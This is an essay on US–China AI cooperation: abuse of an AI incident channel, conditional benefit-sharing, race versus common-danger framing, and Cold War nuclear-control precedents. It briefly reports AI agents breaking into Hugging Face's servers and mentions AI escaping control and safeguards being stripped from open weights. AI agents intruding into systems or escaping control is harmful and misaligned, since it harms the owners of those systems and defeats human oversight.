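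Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether a session of the dialogue took place. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a report carried by IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), had taken the promised "next exchange" to be the leaders' own meeting. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The public accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing methods.

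The leaders settled little that would govern the channel. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), is more general. It quotes Xi as calling for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

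### What either side could gain by abusing the channel

A government could keep quiet about its own accidents while learning from its rival's reports. The honest side would be no worse informed than before, and it could stop reporting once it noticed the imbalance. It would suffer real harm only if it took its rival's silence as evidence that nothing was wrong and watched for danger less carefully.

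A false alarm could be more useful. One government might warn that its rival's model had escaped, hoping the rival would shut down a valuable system or reveal in its reply how closely it monitors its own laboratories. But an alert does not oblige anyone to act, and after several false ones the rival would soon ignore all of that government's warnings, including genuine ones.

The most dangerous abuse might be for a state to launch a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. The victim might then hesitate to respond. This excuse would have become more believable in 2026, after AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the attacker would have to admit that the attack came from its side, which attackers usually try to hide.

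Governments could also use genuine reports as propaganda. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident would have to expect Washington to cite it to support that argument, which would probably lead to fewer reports.

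A request for talks can be used against the government that makes it. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times. Such comments do little damage by themselves, but they may discourage a government from asking for help in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine calls would also make any single call look less like an admission of weakness.

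These abuses could do serious harm, but the channel carries only what a government chooses to send. Neither side can use it to see into the other's data centres or switch off the other's chips. The White House also seems determined to keep the arrangement limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A limited agreement leaves little to capture, but it also does less good.

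The two governments could make the channel more useful without making it much easier to abuse. Bucknall and colleagues note that any protocol for reporting incidents would have to specify the type and size of incident, the information to share and who should receive it. A short form could give the time, the kind of system, the likely targets and the steps that would protect them, but leave out how the model works. In the cargo ship case, an American caller would still have revealed that the United States was tracking the ship, so some alerts will always give away information the sender would rather keep secret.

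### Computing power, models and money

Two AI powers can trade information because each has some that the other wants. Countries without leading AI companies have less to trade, so proposals for including them usually rely on benefit-sharing. The benefits take three main forms, and either the provider or the recipient could capture any of them.

A country can share computing power by exporting chips or by renting out time in its own data centres. Exported chips stay with the recipient, who could use them to train military systems or resell them to the provider's rival. Rented time is easier to monitor and cut off, which protects the provider but also lets it threaten to cut off its customers. The US government already treats rented computing power as strategic. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including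 chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent time. Small amounts of computing power are the least dangerous to share, because a recipient could not do much by misusing them. A hospital system or a set of safety tests needs far less than training a frontier model does.

A provider can share a model by letting people send it questions over the internet or by giving them its weights. The second option makes recipients more independent but leaves the provider less able to do anything about misuse. Access over the internet lets the provider block dangerous requests, but it also lets the provider read what foreign officials ask, and a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Huxiu reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation in September 2026, shortly before the summit. A recipient that holds the weights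 can work in private without fear of losing access, but it can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back.

Sharing money does not directly transfer technical capability. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A recipient could spend this money on weapons or AI, but a country without chips or skilled engineers could not quickly turn it into a frontier model. The provider is the greater danger, because it might use payments to buy diplomatic support or announce a fund and never fill it. A broken promise of money does less direct harm than a misused model, though it may make poorer countries distrust the next offer.

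### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe proposes making benefits conditional on safety rules. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for advanced AI chips, and under the proposal they would use this position to build a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI for safety. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together, for instance through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

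A government that wanted only to hold back a rival could adopt the export controls and ignore the rest, without writing new rules for its own companies or sharing anything. The harm from this is smaller than it looks, because the United States imposed its 2022 chip controls before O'Keefe's proposal. But the plan could still make stricter controls easier to defend, since officials could describe them as part of a scheme to share AI with the world.

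One remedy is a treaty whose controls lapse if members fail to regulate their own companies or deliver the benefits they promised. The treaty could also include public conditions under which any country, including China, could join. A government could leave these clauses out of its own version, but the omission would be easy to see.

Competition between providers may also produce more generous offers with weaker safety conditions. The United States and China already make rival AI offers to other countries. Suppose Washington offers a country benefits worth 10 in return for safety rules that reduce its gain by 6, while Beijing offers benefits worth 7 with rules that reduce it by 1. The country gains 4 from the American offer and 6 from the Chinese one. Washington can win the country back by raising its benefits above 12 or by relaxing its rules, and it would spend less by relaxing the rules.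 If the shared technology is dangerous, capture is no longer harmless, so common minimum conditions for both providers matter more than the size of either offer.

The timing of the benefits affects whether recipients keep to the rules. Imagine benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, in return for following rules that cost 6 a year. A country that complies gains 40 over the decade. A country that cheats in secret avoids that cost and collects benefits through the year inspectors catch it. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it each year, it can expect about 20, so it does better by complying. If they have only a one-in-five chance, it can expect about 45, more than it would gain by complying. If the provider hands over all the benefits at the start, the country gains more by cheating however good the inspections are. Benefit-sharing of this kind therefore needs both working verification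 and benefits that arrive gradually.

### Dependence, leverage and false reports

A country that relies on foreign chips and models may never learn to build its own, and rivals are especially wary of this. Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence but had ordered few of them while it built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne. This suggests that access to American chips may be a weak incentive for a country that can make its own, even less advanced ones. Smaller countries have fewer alternatives, though they can reduce their dependence by dealing with several suppliers and keeping some computing power at home. Relying on another country for a safety test or a vaccine is also less worrying than relying on it for a system that runs the tax office.

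Leverage is harder to remove, because conditional benefits work only if the provider can withhold them. The same power lets a provider make new demands once its partners rely on it. Safety talks are vulnerable to leverage too. A Fudan University analysis published in May 2026 noted that trade negotiators were reportedly coordinating the US–China talks on AI, and predicted that the talks would lean towards trade and export controls. The American trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda in September, Huxiu reported, which at least stopped either side from openly trading safety warnings for chips. But either side could still suspend the talks over an unrelated quarrel, as China did with several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

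An agreement can narrow this power by listing the only grounds for stopping a benefit, requiring several months' notice and letting a neutral panel decide whether anyone has broken the rules. Warnings about immediate danger should probably be unconditional, since each side wants to receive them even when they are on bad terms.

False and selective reports are the most serious weakness of reciprocal access, because a government that can fake its share of an exchange can get the other side's information without revealing its own. Some information, such as test scores, is easier to check. Both sides could run the same test on their models inside the protected environments that engineers have proposed for verification, then release the scores at the same moment so that neither could adjust its answer after seeing the other's.

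Incidents are harder to check because outsiders don't know how many there were. Even so, hiding them carries some risk. Suppose a government has 15 serious incidents and reports 10. If its rival learns of three of the 15 at random, through journalists, whistleblowers or spies, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of the three was not reported. In practice the chance of discovery would be lower, because a government guards most closely the incidents it most wants to hide.

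## Arguing for cooperation from national advantage or from common danger

A well-designed agreement still needs a government that wants it, and officials may remember an advocate's reasons long after they have dropped the plan. If an advocate warns that superintelligence will decide the balance of power, and that the great powers should therefore limit it together, a minister may accept only the first claim.

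Advocates of cooperation disagree about how to argue for it. Some appeal to national interest from the start because they think governments adopt only what serves them. Others reject security framing, which presents AI as a threat to the nation that justifies exceptional measures, because they think it makes a race more likely.

### Making the case to a competitor

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner took the Trump administration's priorities as given and looked for a deal that would fit them. They argued that export controls had slowed China's progress toward very powerful AI but could not stop it. Ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance, so the United States could not rely forever on having more chips. If China was going to have powerful AI anyway, Americans would be safer with guardrails on Chinese systems.

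Brundage and Werner also thought Trump might find such a deal easier than other presidents would, because he preferred bargains based on shared interests to alliances based on shared values. An administration that cared less about spreading liberal democracy would have one less quarrel with Beijing. They added a commercial reason for a deal, since a reputation for safety could help American companies sell AI abroad.

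Seventeen months later, Trump and Xi agreed to their AI dialogue and incident channel. Scott Bessent defended the dialogue in a similar spirit, telling a New York audience that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and that relations should rest on "balance and reciprocity", ChinaTechNews reported. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An appeal to national advantage may have helped start the talks, and concern for that advantage may have kept them small, though either could have happened without anyone writing an essay.

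Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain states from racing to build superintelligence. A state close to building it would endanger every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by spying on it, then secretly interfere with training runs and, if that failed, attack the data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

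There is disagreement about whether the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. The idea would also be easy to capture. Tools for disabling Chinese data centres would be useful to the US government in a quarrel over Taiwan or trade, and a government that had built them would want to use any treaty that disclosed the data centres' locations to find targets.

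*Superintelligence Strategy* at least assumes that both sides can make the threat, whereas *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends chip export controls, a policy that only one side controls. It argues that export controls make everyone safer by reducing the number of countries that can build very powerful AI. The essay responds to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans damage safety work with China by calling export controls "AI safety". It concedes that the controls create winners and losers, and that people who want powerful AI in few hands will disagree about whose hands those should be. It concludes that American researchers should not expect Chinese colleagues to help with the controls. It proposes that some institutions work on controls while others, such as the evaluation group METR and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, talk to Chinese developers.

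This is a fair defence of the policy but a weaker defence of calling it "safety". The essay compares chip controls with nuclear non-proliferation, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty also committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and share civilian technology. American chip controls place no limit on American AI, and neither does the Chip Security Act, a 2025 proposal to put location checks on exported chips. A government that can call such measures "safety" benefits from the word without accepting any restraint.

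The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, held from 1969 to 1972, are a more encouraging precedent. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that Richard Nixon and his advisers used the talks partly to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where America was stronger. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which the Soviet Union had been building quickly, but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, an area where American engineers were ahead. So a government that wants an advantage can still sign real limits. However, the competition over warheads continued. Within a few years Soviet missiles had multiple warheads too, and both arsenals grew.

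### Securing the nation and securing humanity

Securitisation theory, which scholars of international relations developed in the 1990s, suggests why the choice of argument might matter so much. An issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. The audience then accepts measures it would normally refuse. If smoke from a power station drifted across a border and killed ten people a year, almost nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the station. If a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a normal response.

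In 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten dangers that could threaten all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the loss of biodiversity. Sears found two competing accounts of who needed protecting. Either the danger threatened humanity, so states had to restrain themselves together, or it threatened the nation, which had to stay ahead of its rivals. Where the great powers failed to deal with a danger, the national account had prevailed. After 1945, for example, fear of losing a nuclear arms race kept them from putting atomic energy under international control. The humanity account had more influence on the responses to the ozone hole, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, though none of these responses was a complete success.

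In 2024 Gideon Futerman used this distinction to criticise *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay in favour of racing. Futerman counted 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity. The word "existential" appeared seven times, three times to describe the race with China and only once clearly to mean the danger from AI itself. Aschenbrenner presented the race as a forecast, but Futerman thought the essay would help bring it about by leading officials to see China as the threat. Futerman also expected safety researchers to lose influence once AI became a national security project, as happened to the atomic scientists who wanted international control.

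Sears's evidence has two weaknesses. The definition of failure includes failing to reduce the danger, so the link between failure and a lack of protection is partly true by definition. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Two states that deeply distrust each other will tend to describe new weapons in national terms and will also find it hard to cooperate, so changing the description might not change much else. The cases suggest that national framing and failed cooperation go together, but they can't show how many of the failures a different argument would have prevented.

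### Racing against one's own interests

Other critics set aside the danger to humanity and argue that racing is bad for the country that does it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It argues that the greater this advantage, the more dangerous it is to race for it. A country about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack before it was too late. The leader, in a hurry, would be more likely to lose control of its AI. If it kept control, whoever commanded the system might be powerful enough to ignore elections and courts.

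*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, much like the game that Abraham and colleagues modelled. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of these payoffs matters to the argument.

What it leaves out is that a country can influence whether its rival races. Let a be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and b the chance that the rival races if the country races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − a) and racing is worth 4 − 2b, so holding back is better when

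2b − 3a > 1.

Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race against a country that races but only 20% likely to race against one that holds back (both figures are invented). Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. If the 20% rises to 30%, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing becomes the better choice. If the rival will do the same thing in either case, racing is always better. The argument for restraint therefore works only if the rival can see what the other country is doing and respond to it.

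If the race itself is dangerous enough, whether a country should hold back depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. If both countries' payoffs fall by 2 whenever at least one of them races, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so too. Even a government persuaded that racing is dangerous would therefore need evidence about what its rival will do, which verification is supposed to supply.

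Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deliberately argue from national self-interest, which they regard as less demanding than a moral case. Brundage and Werner are on the other side of the usual division, but they also ask a government to consider what would be good for its own country.

### How the race story spread

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and colleagues, traces how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. Lu set out much of this history in Transformer. In 2017, the year China released its AI plan, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

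Defence companies used the race to argue for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI and Palantir both won large contracts. Wang and Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a third co-author. In January 2025, shortly before it came out, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Their argument for deterrence may still be right, but a Chinese reader could reasonably doubt that its purpose was restraint.

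Other companies used the story against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. A year later OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI Action Plan, partly to argue for relaxing copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found the same argument in debates about antitrust law, data privacy and public money for AI.

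American politicians of both parties came to describe AI as a competition with China. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". At a Senate hearing that May, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation that would not slow American companies down.

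American officials have used the race story to justify opposite policies. Under Joe Biden, they used it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, officials and Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology as widely as possible. Safety advocates who use the story to get officials' attention therefore have little control over what officials will do with it.

Lu's article shows that companies found the race useful, but not that they created it. Lu allows that some of them believed what they said. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed two research organisations in the story, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

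Many critics go further and say that the story brings about the race it describes. He and Heeks, reviewing the literature on an "AI cold war", report the objection that such talk reinforces militarisation. A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) likewise warns that the race could become self-fulfilling. This claim depends on Chinese leaders having heard the American story and acted on it, and the evidence for that is thin. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points to China's $47.5 billion chip fund and its restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making advanced chips, but describes these as responses to American trade restrictions. They show that China reacts to American actions, but are much weaker evidence of how it reacts to speeches.

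### Safety language in military use

Warnings of danger to humanity can also be captured. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of AI Now, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to get AI into military use faster.

Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on an older meaning of safety. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found formal risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. Engineers could estimate the danger, but the public and its representatives had to decide how much was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West find no agreed threshold of this kind for AI. They say that technologists have instead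 borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and loosened their meaning, so that a system can look safe enough for military use without meeting the standards required of other military equipment.

Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence here concerns words and standards more than particular decisions, and it doesn't establish how many military systems would have stayed out of service if nobody had talked about AI safety. The residual harm could be small if the armed forces wanted the technology anyway. Even so, the charge should worry people who prefer to argue from common danger, because their vocabulary is part of what Khlaaf and Myers West say has been captured. The two also make a national case for stricter standards, warning that unreliable AI in American weapons and infrastructure could give China an advantage.

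### Can an argument for advantage lead to restraint?

Aschenbrenner's plan was to race first and slow down once the United States had a lead. Futerman doubts that a government could do both. To build the lead, officials would have to believe that the nation's survival depended on staying ahead, and they would then have to decide that they could risk slowing down to work on safety. The Manhattan Project, begun for fear of a German bomb, carried on after Germany's defeat. Officials might not even know that they were ahead. In the late 1950s many American leaders believed that a "missile gap" favoured the Soviet Union, when the United States in fact had more missiles.

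SALT is evidence to the contrary, since an administration determined to compete did accept limits. But Nixon signed them while the competition was still going on, and nobody had to be persuaded to stop competing first. A proposal that appeals to national advantage is safer if the restraint begins at once. If restraint comes only after victory, a competitor can carry out the parts of the plan it wants and stop before it has to limit itself.

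### Can common danger move a government?

Grace Werner has argued both ways. In the 2024 essay, Werner warned that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and China would push China to race. But Werner also admitted that with this framing AI companies had found essentially the only method that still won support from both American parties, and that hostility to China had helped fund action on climate change. *America First Meets Safety First*, which Werner wrote with Brundage the following year, appeals to American interests without casting China as an enemy.

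The successes Sears found are only loosely comparable to AI. Companies could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer at a bearable cost, and no army depended on them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a large programme. AI could bring far more money and military power than either, so the temptation to ignore a warning about common danger is stronger.

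Warning of the common danger may also strengthen that temptation. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This dismissal leaves governments poorly prepared for AI that escapes control, but it also makes them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A successful warning would end their complacency about both AI escaping control and a rival building it. An official who comes to believe that AI could overpower humanity may also conclude that whoever controls it could overpower everyone else.

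Arguing from common danger can also draw political attacks at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of helping Chinese propaganda, Transformer reported. Survey experiments can test which words the public prefers, but they can't test how a security agency will use an argument several years later.

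Part of the disagreement comes from treating national interest and national advantage as the same thing. The United States and China each have an interest in the other's AI staying under human control. An argument from that interest can persuade both governments at once, while an argument from advantage can't, because whatever one side gains over the other, the other loses.

A warning can also name a dangerous activity instead of a dangerous country. DeepSeek published its model's weights, so anyone could download them and remove the safeguards. The American reaction focused on the company being Chinese. A warning about releasing the weights of very capable models would have applied equally to Meta, which had been publishing its own models' weights for years. The US government could not have used that warning against China without also restricting one of the largest American companies.

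## Whether equal terms survived in nuclear diplomacy

Nobody has tried symmetric verification on AI, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued about equal terms throughout the Cold War. Three of their proposals help show whether equal terms protect a plan from misuse: the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, the Soviet draft treaty that answered it, and President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 offer to let each country photograph the other from the air. All three promised some form of equal treatment, but the governments that proposed them also used them as propaganda against each other.

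### A plan that would have been equal in the end

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to develop a policy on atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the consultants' plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

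The consultants did not think inspection would be enough, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Governments could do safer work under licence. A government found running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the agreement, whatever the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

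The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) finds every sign that the proposal was seriously intended. As written, it met many of the requirements for symmetric verification, since the same rules would bind everyone and no single government would run the system.

The terms would have been unequal until the system was complete, because the United States had the only atomic bombs and the only factories for making them. Under the schedule in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, while the American bombs and factories stayed where they were until some later stage. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan broke down before it was complete, the United States would still be "in a favorable position". Acheson added in his covering letter that the country need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even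 when the Authority opened.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces these stages to Acheson's committee. Lilienthal's group added them reluctantly, fearing that they would imply distrust and make the plan look American. The committee wanted them because Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime science, had pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies. If atomic weapons had vanished overnight, the two countries would have been equal in bombs, but the Soviet Union would have been the stronger power.

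If the plan had collapsed just after the survey, the United States would have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had and where it was, and would still have had its bombs. The Soviet Union would have learned about the uranium that American officials were secretly buying up around the world, but would not have gained any of it. Those officials claimed in December 1945 to control 97% of the world's uranium output.

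### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946, in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival treaty, which the United Nations issued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946).

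| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns raw materials and runs dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities, with looser control of mines | Governments keep their own facilities |
| Sequence | Survey of raw materials comes early; American bombs go at a later stage, still to be negotiated | Much the same; bomb-making stops once controls and punishments are in force | All bombs destroyed within three months; controls follow |
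| Penalties | None laid down; a violation warns other states to act | Swift punishment for five listed offences | Each government punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect violators | Veto kept |

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for lessons about AI, states that Baruch handed mining and refining to private industry. Baruch's speech was less definite. He proposed bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", with different arrangements for different deposits, and disturbing existing owners as little as possible.

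Baruch hardly changed the order of steps in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey among the central elements of Baruch's plan, but the earlier report had already made it the Authority's first job. They call the survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have studied Soviet resources and then walked away having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in 1946. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. This objection would also have applied to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan without Baruch's revisions.

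Baruch himself added the penalties and the ban on vetoes. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block punishment by the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters, arguing that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants. Lilienthal's group had also estimated about a year, but thought this was enough warning for other countries to respond. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties as unworkable.

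Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto did not matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council, and if they were unwilling to fight, no voting rule would help. Removing the veto therefore added little to anyone's safety, but it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who judged that it let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

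All five great powers would have lost the veto, but the United States had far more supporters at the United Nations. Majority voting does not give both sides shared control if one of them can always count on the majority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, expected that the United States would in practice control any international authority.

### The vote, and whether a fairer plan could have passed

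Skobel'tsyn also warned the Soviet government in October 1946 that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Documents from Stalin's files, discussed by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve an offer of permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Molotov explained that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on the subject. Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The inspections the Soviets later described were periodic visits to declared sites, with almost no provision for secret ones.

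On 30 December the Commission adopted its report, based largely on Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*). Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, only took up the report afterwards and sent it back in March 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says the plan no longer had any prospect of adoption by then. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

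Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes might have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Many American officials supported international control only as long as it required no real sacrifice. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the bomb. On this view, the plan had almost no chance even before Baruch's revisions damaged it.

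Wu is more open to the possibility of a missed opportunity. Wu suggests, while admitting that nobody can prove it, that the Soviets might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised their control of Eastern Europe. Wu also points to a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote, and blames Baruch for not exploring it, although Baruch had resigned by then. Neither possibility much weakens the case that Stalin wanted a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that they draw on a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

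In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei suggests that the plan tried to do too much at once, and that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. A smaller agreement might also have been easier to keep equal, since neither side would have had to make a large concession first.

Capture of the Baruch Plan probably left the world little worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. But both countries would have built bombs anyway. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and nothing suggests that it would have grown more slowly without Baruch's speech. The plan did make it possible to claim that the Soviet Union had turned down peace. In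 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan. The residual harm would have been enormous if Truman had taken that advice, but he did not attack, and others were calling for preventive war independently of the plan.

### Joker clauses

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that each side in the Cold War made offers designed to please the public, but included in each at least one condition that the other side could not accept. They called this condition the "joker". When the rival refused, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. The trick worked partly because, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out, people often take the existence of talks as evidence of cooperation.

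The Soviet draft convention of 1946 shows that a joker can consist of equal terms. Its first promise was that no country would ever use atomic weapons. The Soviet Union would have given up nothing at the time, while the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet armies in Europe.

The next promise was to stop making and keeping such weapons. This would have required the Americans to close factories that everyone knew about and the Soviets to abandon a secret programme, but the convention gave nobody the means to check whether the Soviets had done so.

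Every country was then to destroy its existing bombs within three months. The clause treated all countries alike, but only one had any bombs, so only that country would have had to disarm. Even that might not have lasted long, because the Soviets agreed that the nuclear fuel inside the bombs should be kept. In 1947, the Commission's members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

The convention also declared violations a crime against humanity and left each government to punish them under its own laws. Such laws might deter a private company or a rogue scientist, but they would not stop a government from running its own bomb programme.

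Gromyko's accompanying resolution proposed two committees. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, where the Americans had more to give. The other would study ways to make sure countries complied. The Soviets themselves recognised that a ban might come into force with no guarantee that an agreement on controls would follow.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians believe the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept its proposal. But a government can sincerely want a clause that it expects the other side to reject. The Soviet Union had reason to fear being outvoted, so its defence of the veto may have been sincere, and so may Baruch's attack on it. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian who sees the whole Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy, but they also give other explanations for Baruch's changes, including vanity and a wish to protect the United States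 if the Soviets cheated.

One way to tell a joker from a real requirement is to ask whether the proposer would sign without it. In January 1952 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the ban come before international control and offered to let both take effect together. But it also insisted on limiting what the controllers could do inside a country. Inspections had replaced timing as the obstacle, which suggests either that Moscow did not want an agreement or that its concern had been secrecy all along.

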